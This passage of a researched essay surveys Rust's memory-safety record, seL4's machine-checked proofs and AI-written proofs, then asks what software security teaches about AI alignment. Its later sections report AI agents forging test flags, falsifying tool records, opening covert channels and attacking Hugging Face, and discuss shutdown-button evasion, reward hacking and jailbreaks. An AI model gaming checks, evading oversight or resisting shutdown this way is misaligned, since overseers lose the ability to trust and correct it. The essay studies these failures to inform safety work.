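Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory safety flaws per million lines, while its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in roughly 5 million lines, and that flaw never reached a public release. With only one case, the true rate could easily be higher, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, would still be around 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate.

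People have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code than in the Rust code. Given the average flaw lifetime from Alexopoulos and colleagues, people would find about 22% of flaws within a year and 39% within two. Even if all the Rust code were only a year old, correcting for this would multiply its flaw rate by less than five.

The other biases are harder to measure. Nobody chose at random which parts of Android to write in Rust. The highest rates for C and C++ come from parts such as media and Bluetooth, which handle untrusted data, and the Rust components are newer and may have better designs. The most careful programmers may also have been the first to learn Rust, though Vander Stoep says many of Android's developers use both languages. These differences probably exaggerate the benefit, but they would have to be enormous to explain a thousandfold gap.

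Differences between the components being changed could more easily explain why Rust also seems to save time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend 25% less time in review. Developers undo medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep's comparison accounts for the size of a change but not for the component it affects, and changing an old component with many connections to the rest of Android is probably riskier in any language.

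### What Rust doesn't prevent

The one vulnerability counted in Vander Stoep's estimate was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads image files. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that the program isn't allowed to touch. An overflow therefore crashes the program before it can damage anything else, so this one couldn't be exploited on phones with Scudo. But some manufacturers don't use Scudo. The crash report also didn't show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response.

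About 4% of Android's Rust code, or around 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many memory safety flaws per line as C++, they would contain around 200. People should have found more than 40 of those even if the code were only a year old, but they found only one. Vander Stoep suggests the number is so low because most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks and reviewers look at them more carefully.

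Unsafe code has caused problems elsewhere. *Rust's First Linux CVE* describes a flaw in the kernel's Rust version of Binder, the driver that lets Android apps communicate with each other. Two parts of the program could change the same list at once, which corrupted it and could crash the machine. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to help find memory safety bugs in Rust's own standard library. Ordinary safe code could trigger some of these bugs, so programmers can follow all the rules and still be exposed.

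The boundary between languages is another weak point. Rust and C++ often run in the same process, where a C++ error can overwrite memory that the Rust code relies on. Calls between the two also need unsafe code somewhere. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to make it easier to combine the languages safely.

Rust's compiler also doesn't check whether a program does what it is supposed to do. A Rust version of the photo company's website could still show private photos to strangers. *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* (Arthur) describes an audit of uutils, a Rust rewrite of the basic commands in Ubuntu Linux. In April 2026 Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils, and the compiler's ownership and borrowing checks had caught none of them. *Denial of Fuzzing* (Check Point Research, 2025) reports a vulnerability in a new Rust part of the Windows kernel.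 Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in May 2025.

### Rewriting the old code

Google advises against rewriting everything, since code that people have searched for years should have few flaws left. A rewrite can also introduce new errors, as the uutils audit showed. But Google made its argument before AI models could search old code so effectively, and as with OpenBSD, that code may still contain many flaws that people and fuzzers missed.

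Android's updates from late 2026 suggest that this could be a serious problem. According to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), the November update fixed over 200 vulnerabilities, about ten times the usual monthly number in 2022. That total includes all kinds of flaws, so it doesn't show how many were memory errors in old code. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists 85 more fixes in December. One was for a bug that could make the decoder for MPEG-2, a 1990s video format, write outside its memory and let an attacker run code without any action by the user. Google knew of no attacks using any of the 85 vulnerabilities.

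AI is also making rewrites easier. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using it to help convert giflib, a C library for GIF images, to Rust. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is a much larger example. *The Day AI Wrote a Million Lines of Rust* reports that two developers and their AI tools converted it to Rust in six days, producing 1,009,257 lines. Bun was previously written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, as saying that many of Bun's bugs were memory errors that safe Rust prevents.

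IFP, a US think tank, wants to do the same for important open-source C libraries whose maintainers have few resources. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* expresses doubt that language models can rewrite all the old code. One difficulty is that C doesn't record which part of a program owns a piece of memory, so the translator has to work that out. A line-by-line translation would need many unsafe blocks and could keep the original flaws. The number of lines converted is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know what share of them is still unsafe.

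Governments have mostly encouraged this change without requiring it. Security Boulevard reports that in December 2023 the cybersecurity agencies of five countries urged developers to use memory-safe languages. In the United States, CISA set January 2026 as the target for companies to publish their memory-safety plans. *Industry, Policy, and Deployment Data* describes CISA's pledge as voluntary.

The processor could check memory accesses in code that would take too much work to rewrite. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, stores limits with every pointer (a value that holds a memory address). The processor stops any access outside those limits, and a hidden tag prevents the program from forging a pointer. Developers can recompile much of their existing C code for such a processor with few changes. But each pointer takes up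 twice as much memory, and stopping use-after-free errors requires additional software. Arm released a prototype called Morello in 2022. Phones would need new chips to use CHERI, and Apple has instead put memory tagging into its newest chips.

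## seL4: an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof

Formal verification can go further than Rust's compiler, which rules out most memory errors but can't check whether a program does what its users want. People write down what the program should do, prove mathematically that the code does it, and have a computer check every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that a team in Sydney finished proving correct in 2009. Its developers know of no flaw found since then in the code the proof covers. Attackers can still exploit what the proof leaves out, such as processor timing. The work also took so long that few other projects tried it. In late 2026, AI models began to write such proofs for far more code.

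### A kernel small enough to prove

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It decides which program runs next, which memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. A single flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In Linux the kernel also contains the file systems, the network code and the drivers for thousands of devices. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code, which probably contain thousands of bugs.

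seL4, which Heiser helped create, is a microkernel. Its designers left out everything that can run as an ordinary program. A graphics driver on seL4 has no more power than the photo viewer, so an attacker who takes it over reaches only the memory and devices the driver was allowed to use. The first verified version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, instructions written directly for the processor. Anderson's panel had asked in 1972 for a security mechanism small enough for people to analyze completely, and this one finally was.

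*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how the developers also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. The kernel runs on one processor core and mostly ignores interruptions while it handles a request, so the team rarely had to consider what other code might do before the request was finished. The programmers also gave up some features of C, such as the `goto` statement.

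These choices didn't make the kernel slow. An attempt at UCLA in the 1970s had completed only 20% of its proofs after five person-years, and its simplifications slowed that kernel down about tenfold. seL4 could pass a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly. (The team added this fast route to the proof later.)

### Refinement

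The proof shows that the C code refines the specification, meaning the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. Suppose the photo company sells prints, and a program tracks the orders waiting for the printer. The specification treats these orders as a set with one operation, which removes any one order and returns it, or returns nothing if the set is empty.

The C program keeps the orders in an array, with `n` as the number of orders:

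```
int next_order(void) {
    n = n - 1;
    return orders[n];
}
```

The prover first defines when the program and the specification match. Here, the specification's set must contain exactly the orders from `orders[0]` to `orders[n-1]`. The prover then has to show that, from any matching state, each step of the program corresponds to a step the specification allows, and that the two match again afterwards. If orders 17, 42 and 58 are waiting, the program returns 58 and leaves 17 and 42. The specification allows the removal of any order, so it can remove 58 too, and the two still match.

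If no orders are waiting, the program reads the memory just before the array and sets `n` to −1. The specification allows neither, so the prover can't finish until someone adds a check for an empty list. The prover has to cover this case, which a tester might never think to try.

Another problem arises if order 58 is in the array twice. The program removes one copy and leaves the other, but the set no longer contains 58. The prover therefore needs an invariant, a fact that is true before and after every operation. Here, the invariant is that no order appears twice. Every other function that changes the array must preserve it, including functions unrelated to printing. seL4's proof has over 150 invariants, and they took about 80% of the effort in its first stage.

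### From the specification to the machine code

seL4's abstract specification describes the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel. Below it is an executable model, which adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated this model from a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about than C, and then rewrote the kernel in C by hand to make it fast. One refinement proof connects the specification to the model, and a second connects the model to the C code. Both use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. An unproved step in Isabelle carries the word "sorry", and according to the seL4 Foundation, the team eliminated the last one on July 29, 2009.

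The proof holds no matter what other programs do, even malicious ones. Nothing they send can make the kernel crash, get stuck in an endless loop or write past the end of a buffer.

At that point the team still had to trust the compiler, which is much larger than seL4 and has its own bugs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed most of the need for this trust. They converted each C function and its compiled version into the same kind of graph, then used automatic solvers to prove that the compiled version does only what the C code allows. This worked when the compiler optimized the code lightly, which typically made the kernel 15% to 25% slower. With the usual, heavier optimization, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

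A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The team therefore proved two security properties of the specification, including integrity, which means that a program can change only the data it has permission to change. This work took only 7.4 person-months, because the specification is much simpler than the C code and the refinement proof shows that the result also holds for the code.

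Confidentiality means that a program can't obtain information it has no permission to read. This is harder to prove, because examining a single run of the kernel doesn't show whether a program has obtained such information. The proof compares two runs in which the data program A can read starts out the same, but program B's secrets differ. If the data A can read is still the same in both runs after every step, A has obtained no information about the secrets.

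Refinement doesn't automatically preserve confidentiality. The print program's specification lets it return any waiting order, so a version that returns order 17 if another customer has paid and order 58 if not would meet the specification but reveal whether that customer has paid. Klein and colleagues had to remove such free choices from seL4's specification and repair the earlier proofs. That took 18.5 person-months, almost as much effort as the confidentiality proofs.

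### Twenty person-years and 160 bugs

Klein and colleagues give these figures for the work up to 2014:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving that the compiled code matches the C code | 2.0 |
| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality | 3.4 |

The main proof therefore took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel. It was 200,000 lines long including its libraries, or 23 lines for every line of C. Nine of the proof's 20.5 person-years went into tools that other projects could reuse.

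Klein and colleagues expected that they could design and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, twice what a standard formula predicts for an ordinary kernel of that size. But they had written seL4 itself in 2.2, so by their own record the verified version would take over three times as long. They also compared the cost with conventional security certification at the second-highest level, which by a rule of thumb costs $1,000 per line of code. The seL4 kernel and its main proof cost $362 per line. (The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they later called "an embarrassing typo".)

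Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team began the second refinement proof, and the team found another 144 while working on it. Many were typos or places where a programmer had misread the model. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, but the code checked for zero. The first refinement had already led to about 500 changes in the specification and the model, around half of them because of bugs.

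Testers might also have found many of the 144 bugs with more time, so the numbers don't show that proof finds nine times as many bugs as testing. More importantly, the team knew when it was finished, while searchers in OpenBSD and Firefox could only estimate how many bugs were left.

### What the proof assumes

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the history of computer security is full of "the corpses of security proofs". A proof can fail because its logic is wrong, because its assumptions are unrealistic, or because the property doesn't mean what people thought it meant. Isabelle makes the first very unlikely. The other two depend on a list of assumptions:

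| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as its manual describes | The chip has a design error, or an attacker makes its memory flip bits |
| The assembly code and cache handling are correct | The kernel restores the wrong data when it switches programs |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, is correct | The kernel starts in a state the proof doesn't cover |
| Devices can't write to memory on their own | A malicious device overwrites the kernel |
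| Someone has set up the permissions correctly | Two programs that should be separate share memory |
| The specification describes what people want | The kernel reliably does the wrong thing |

The proofs also apply only to certain versions of seL4, so a company can easily use one that nobody has proved correct. By March 2026, there was still no proof for a kernel running on several cores. In June, Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of this work, verified a version for RISC-V processors that guarantees processor time to critical tasks, a step Heiser had not expected until 2027. It completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August.

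### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that broke a widely shared assumption about hardware. Processors save time by guessing what a program will need next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

In Meltdown, a malicious program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory. The processor eventually blocks the read, but affected chips first run the program's next instructions using the secret byte. The attacker has written those instructions to load one of 256 locations in the program's own memory into the cache, depending on the byte's value. The program then times a read of each location. The fastest read is from the location already in the cache, and its position reveals the byte. Spectre is similar,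 but it gets another program to use its own secrets in this way.

A kernel can follow its specification perfectly and still leak data like this. seL4's proof uses a model of the machine that has no caches or clock, so it can't represent differences in timing. Klein and colleagues had warned in 2014 that the confidentiality theorem was "not an iron-clad statement of security" and didn't cover timing. No theorem turned out to be false, but anyone who took "confidentiality" in its everyday sense would have wrongly expected the proof to rule out such leaks. seL4's developers had to add a Meltdown defense for Intel processors, much as Linux's developers did.

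Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed a more general answer in *Time Protection* (2019). Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory, and the paper proposed that they also stop programs from affecting each other's timing. Its version of seL4 gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache and its own copy of the kernel. When the kernel switches between groups, it clears the smaller caches that the groups have to share. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, which would leak information to the next program, so the kernel waits until the switch has taken a fixed amount of time before it continues.

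The processors they tested offered no way to clear everything, so some leaks remained. Researchers later added an instruction that does this to an experimental RISC-V processor, where it closed the channels they measured with little overhead. In 2026 Heiser described the work on timing channels as still in progress.

Most other systems rely on patches to deal with the problem. Researchers keep finding new variants, and chip and software makers keep blocking them one at a time. In September 2025, for example, researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, an attack that let a cloud customer's virtual machine read secrets from the software running it. Linux developers released another patch, over seven years after the first ones.

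### A drone and a helicopter

Starting in 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested formal methods on real vehicles in a program called HACMS. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed it, describes the results. At the start, a red team of professional attackers could take over an ordinary quadcopter drone. Engineers then rewrote its software using memory-safe languages and verified components. The red team got the source code and six weeks to attack the new version, and found no way in.

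The other main test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. The red team started with full control of a Linux system that handled the camera and ran on the same computer as more important software. seL4 kept the two apart, and the team couldn't get out of the Linux system or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

seL4's developers recount a later flight in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter in the air. They compromised some less important parts, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. At the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody managed to compromise it.

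By the standard of Anderson's panel, a system's security is still unknown after a red team finds nothing. HACMS also changed many things at once, so we can't credit the drone's success to any one of them. The helicopter is better evidence for seL4, because the red team began with exactly the kind of access that seL4's integrity proof covers. The proof gives us reason to expect that a more skilled team would have failed too, unless it got around one of the proof's assumptions.

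### Bugs at the edges

No flaw in seL4's verified code is publicly known. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no case in more than 15 years of tests and use in which this code departed from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version.

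The project reported this itself, and its definition of a defect works in its favor, because code that follows a wrong specification doesn't count as defective. But the contrast between verified and unverified code is hard to explain away, since the same developers wrote both. A better test would be to have the AI models that searched Firefox attack seL4. If the proof is as good as it seems, they should find flaws only in the unverified parts.

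Other verified software shows a similar pattern. The seL4 Foundation cites researchers who tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only compiler in which they couldn't find wrongly translated code by early 2011, after about six years of processor time. Its verified middle part had none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler.

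In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that each run across several machines, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the tools that check the proofs. In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but real networks sometimes do. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right.

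Some of these bugs could crash a server or give users wrong answers, so software with a proof still needs testing, but the proof helps testers decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests only the edges, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

In 2026 the same thing happened with a proof that AI agents had written. They had used the proof checker Lean to verify a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that someone then fuzzed it with Claude's help and found two bugs after 105 million runs. Both were in code the proof didn't cover, which attackers can also target. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) explains that one was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs to run.

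### Why so little software has a proof

The most obvious reason is the effort a proof takes. According to Heiser, it grows with the square of the length of the specification, because each new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the others. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. With quadratic growth, a system ten times as large would take 1,100. If its designers could split it into ten separate parts, each the size of seL4, it would take only 110. Real parts are never completely separate, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. A program the size of Firefox would be too much work for human provers even if it could be split up completely.

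Each change to the code can also break the proof. Klein and colleagues recorded what happened when they changed seL4:

| Change to the kernel | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| A small local optimization, one day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| A new request combining existing ones, one day to write | Under a week |
| Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of temporary permission, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

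The last change was small but broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on. Firefox's developers release new versions far too often to wait a year for a change like that. Klein and colleagues point out that the proof does save some work, because nobody has to fix bugs in the code afterward.

The third reason is that most programs have no complete specification. A kernel has a fairly short list of jobs, and people mostly agree on what they are. The photo company could specify that its viewer never writes outside the caption's memory, but a viewer that never shows any pictures would also meet that specification. To rule that out, the company would have to define how every valid picture file should look on the screen, and the specification for a browser or an office program would be enormous.

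Even people who want a verified kernel find seL4 hard to use, because it comes without a file system, network code or drivers. Heiser says that most successful products were built with help from seL4's creators or by companies that hired several of his university's graduates. That has begun to change. NIO has sold electric cars that use seL4 since 2024, and developers can now choose from several ready-made operating systems built on it.

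### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines.

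A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about everything that happens when Linux runs a particular compiled program on an ordinary PC processor. Experts guided AI models through the work.

In November, Google DeepMind did the same for a much more important program, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, while *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as over three million. Among other things, the proof shows that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proof applies to the library's unmodified code, which Signal's developers had not designed to be easy to verify.

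seL4's team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the Signal proof would have taken 650 person-years and the 123 libraries 18,000. AI models probably need more lines for the same job, so these numbers exaggerate the saving. The libraries average almost 1.5 million lines of proof each, seven times as many as the original seL4 proof. But even if nine tenths of that is padding, no human team could have done it. The length matters little for trust, because a small program checks every line.

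Making proofs easier to write should also make verified programs easier to change. If a model can repair a proof overnight, developers no longer have to choose between keeping the proof and improving the program. seL4's team has maintained its proof through years of development, but nobody has yet shown that a model can do the same.

Specifications are harder to automate. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that they are now the bottleneck, along with accurate models of how the software behaves. Both work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but the seL4 record supports them. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalize part of Anthropic's own software. This led to 16 sets of fixes, a good result for a bug search. It doesn't show that the software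 is now correct, because a model that writes both the specification and the proof can prove the wrong thing.

To guard against this, Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications, and didn't let the agents that wrote the proofs change the specifications. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, three times the length of seL4's C code. Other projects can reuse the rules for the processor, but Lean can't check that all of these lines are right, so people have to.

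## Does the record carry over to AI misbehavior?

The software record carries over best where something searches for a way around a fix. Attackers do that to AI systems much as they do to other software, and in 2026 AI agents did it too. One advantage of retraining over patching is that it can reduce many similar failures at once, including some nobody has reported. But we can't tell from the record whether piecemeal repair is safe when a single failure might be unrecoverable, because people survived nearly all software failures and could fix them afterward.

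### Removing an assumption

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used two fictional dialogues to draw lessons from computer security for AI alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert called Coral distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking each one, from a deeper habit of looking for assumptions that a design could do without.

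Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The computer can still recover every password, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because someone who can read two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk. (The layers of defense on a phone can share a weakness in the same way.) A better design stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. To check a login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

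Coral also explains why a program can pass random tests and still be open to attack. A program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is one in 10²³⁰⁰, and random testing would almost certainly never hit one, even at a billion inputs per second until the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. Coral adds that any process that selects for rare, strange outcomes will find such inputs, even if no one intends harm.

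Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that improves itself overnight. When told that it was unlikely to improve fast enough to be dangerous, he answered that a design shouldn't depend on that guess. He thought the system should measure its own progress and stop at a set limit until a programmer lets it continue. For the same reason, he wanted an AI to use only methods its operator has approved, rather than any method the operator hasn't forbidden.

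In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Coral insists that nobody can add security to a finished system. But she concedes that fixing bugs as they show up is probably the best plan for software that can't destroy anything important. Much of the disagreement about AI is therefore over how much damage a failure could do.

elspood's *Security Mindset* reaches a similar conclusion from two decades of security work, and estimates that securing software is several orders of magnitude easier than alignment. That estimate is a guess, but the experience behind it is real. elspood doubts that more than a few substantial programs could go a year without a payout if someone offered a million-dollar bounty.

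### The next-best bad plan

Yudkowsky's more specific claim is that an AI will get around fixes even if no attacker is involved. Suppose the photo company tells an agent to collect as many five-star reviews as possible, and the agent picks whichever plan it expects to produce the most:

| Plan | Expected five-star reviews |
|---|---|
| Write fake reviews | 1,000 |
| Pay strangers to write fake reviews | 950 |
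| Offer refunds in return for five stars | 700 |
| Ask satisfied customers for a review | 80 |

The company forbids the agent to write fake reviews, so the agent pays strangers to write them. After two more prohibitions, the agent asks satisfied customers for reviews, and everything seems fine. Then the company switches to a more capable model, which comes up with a plan that isn't in the table.

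Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for this to happen. The AI has to choose actions by their consequences. The situation has to be too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans, unlike in tic-tac-toe. And the developers have to be unable to define exactly what they want, unlike in chess. A related essay, *Patch resistant*, applies the argument to a shutdown button. If developers penalize an AI for disabling the button, it may arrange to restart after the shutdown. If they penalize that too, it may build another program to carry on its work.

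A commenter named Paul replied on Arbital that the argument counts mainly against an AI that maximizes something subject to a list of exceptions. He wrote that this design "looks totally doomed", so he expected sensible people to build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also end up maximizing something.

Early chatbots fit Paul's view fairly well. They learned from human writing and ratings, and they rarely searched for loopholes. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This training brings back the search that worried Yudkowsky.

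### The message boards at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Tens of thousands of copies were supposed to work separately but did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, which draws on a report by the testing organization METR.

In June, some copies found a way to send each other messages. OpenAI noticed odd network traffic and shut the channel down, but didn't work out what it was for. In July, the copies found a better channel, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands and the number of messages at over 70,000.)

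Design mistakes made some of the tasks impossible. The agents worked out how to forge the "flags", codes that normally prove an agent has solved a task. Two agents then warned the others that the scoring program might check how they had obtained each flag, although OpenAI had never built that check. Some agents falsified the record of which tools they had used. On July 10 the agents began to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the scoring program's source code. Several hundred agents took part. They got in but apparently didn't find the code.

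Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, told this story in reply to the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who had compared alignment to aviation safety. Aviation safety has no grand theory of crashes. Investigators find out why a particular airplane crashed and fix that cause. Alexander asked how often airplanes falsify their flight recorders.

OpenAI closed one channel, and within weeks its agents had found another, which largely fits Yudkowsky's argument. But the incident also had ordinary causes that OpenAI can fix one at a time, including the impossible tasks and the weak isolation between copies. Alexander expects companies to fix the particular problem that caused it, and he cites research suggesting that bad habits from this kind of training don't immediately spread to very different situations.

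### Training doesn't think back

Some machine-learning researchers object that the security analogy casts the training process as an enemy. If a filter blocks 99% of attacks, attackers study it and find the other 1%. If a training method produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time, nobody is working to lower that figure, and the method will be just as good next year. (A company that trained 50 models with it, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, would still have about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad model.)

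They also doubt that an AI must withstand every possible attack. Enough pain or exhaustion can make almost anyone act badly, but most people avoid such situations. A well-behaved AI might similarly avoid inputs that would make it misbehave.

*IABIED Book Review* reports a related argument that neural networks don't behave like rockets or encryption systems. Engineers can often swap neighboring layers of a network with little loss, and larger networks tend to be more robust. That is a good reason to be careful about applying intuitions from those fields to neural networks. But swapping layers is a random disturbance, and Coral's example shows that a system can survive random disturbances for a long time and still fail as soon as somebody looks for a weakness.

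The usual counterargument is that a misaligned AI would reason about how to get around defenses, even though the process that created it doesn't. Those who reject the analogy mostly accept this, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely training is to produce such an AI. The software record provides little evidence on that question.

There is also an intermediate case, because training searches for high scores even though it has no intentions. Take a task that is impossible to solve honestly. An honest attempt scores 0, and a cheat that nobody catches scores 1. Developers catch a share d of the cheating and give it a penalty c. The average score for cheating is then

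(1 − d) − d × c

| Kind of cheating | Share caught (d) | Average score with a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 60% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| Careful | 20% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Very careful | 5% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The small penalty discourages only crude cheating. The large one also discourages careful cheating, but very careful cheating still scores better than honesty, so harsher punishment can teach a model to be harder to catch. Real training is more complicated, and a model punished for crude cheating may well learn to avoid cheating in general. But OpenAI's investigation found evidence of the same kind of pressure. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and that the training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the July attack.

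Removing the impossible tasks works better than raising the penalty for cheating, because honest work can then earn the full score. It is more like hashing stored passwords, which makes stealing them less useful, than like hiding another key.

### Asking for a working attack

lc (2023), in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, accuses the security industry of rewarding people who predict failure. Everyone remembers the warning that came true, and nobody keeps track of the ones that didn't. Gloomy predictions also make security researchers seem more important. Newcomers find it easy to invent attacks that almost work, and then some detail of the real system stops them. lc's example is Rowhammer, a way to flip bits in a computer's memory, which lc says usually fails against large cloud companies because their engineers have planned for it.

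Security researchers give little credit for an attack until someone has a proof of concept, a working demonstration. By that standard, stories about shutdown buttons are weak evidence. The July incident is a demonstration, but only of narrower misbehavior, in which the agents got around a fix and tampered with their own records to score well on a test. They took few steps to hide from people and never discussed copying themselves to unmonitored machines.

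The standard has limits too. Nobody should want a working demonstration of an AI that people can't control. lc's own example shows how a demonstration can lead to too small a repair. In an imagined conversation from the 1980s, a programmer asks for proof that C is dangerous, sees a working buffer overflow and makes the stack non-executable. Attackers then get around this by reusing code already in the program. The demonstration led to a realistic barrier, but the programmer still didn't ask whether the language itself was the problem.

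### What retraining can do that a patch can't

When the photo company adds a length check to the caption code, the loop that copies the file name remains broken. Retraining a model, by contrast, adjusts its weights, the numbers it uses for everything it does, so a few hundred examples can change its behavior in situations that none of them cover.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a large test of how broadly such fixes work. It had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior. For each kind, the agents could see scores on three to five benchmarks that measured it in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguised harmful requests with role-play, different wording or a string of text designed to defeat safeguards. Anthropic withheld one further benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvement was general.

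The best methods substantially reduced the targeted misbehavior, including on the hidden benchmark. They also worked in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. They did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

This is a real point in favor of fixing AI piece by piece, since a patch for one overflow has no comparable effect on the next. But people could already describe and measure all ten failures, and the hidden benchmark couldn't adapt to the new training as an attacker would. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defenses they were testing, they broke most of them. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on that test, says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he wrote "paper after paper after paper" showing that other people's defenses didn't work. Machine learning thus has its own record of failed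 patches, at least where users deliberately attack the model.

The broad effects of training can also be harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

It's also much harder to trace a failure to its cause in a model than in ordinary software. Ozment and Schechter could read old OpenBSD code and find the release in which a flaw first appeared, but a model's weights have no line of code to point to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough cases, developers would remove parts of the data and see whether the behavior changes. Until someone does that, a developer may know that a failure has become rarer without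 knowing why it happened.

### Knowing the rule and keeping it

seL4's developers could say precisely what their kernel should do. Yudkowsky long argued that people can't do the same for human values. If an AI tries to make people smile, it may force them to smile. If it tries to make them feel pleasure, it may drug them. Each correction rules out one mistake, but what people care about has too many independent parts for a few corrections to cover.

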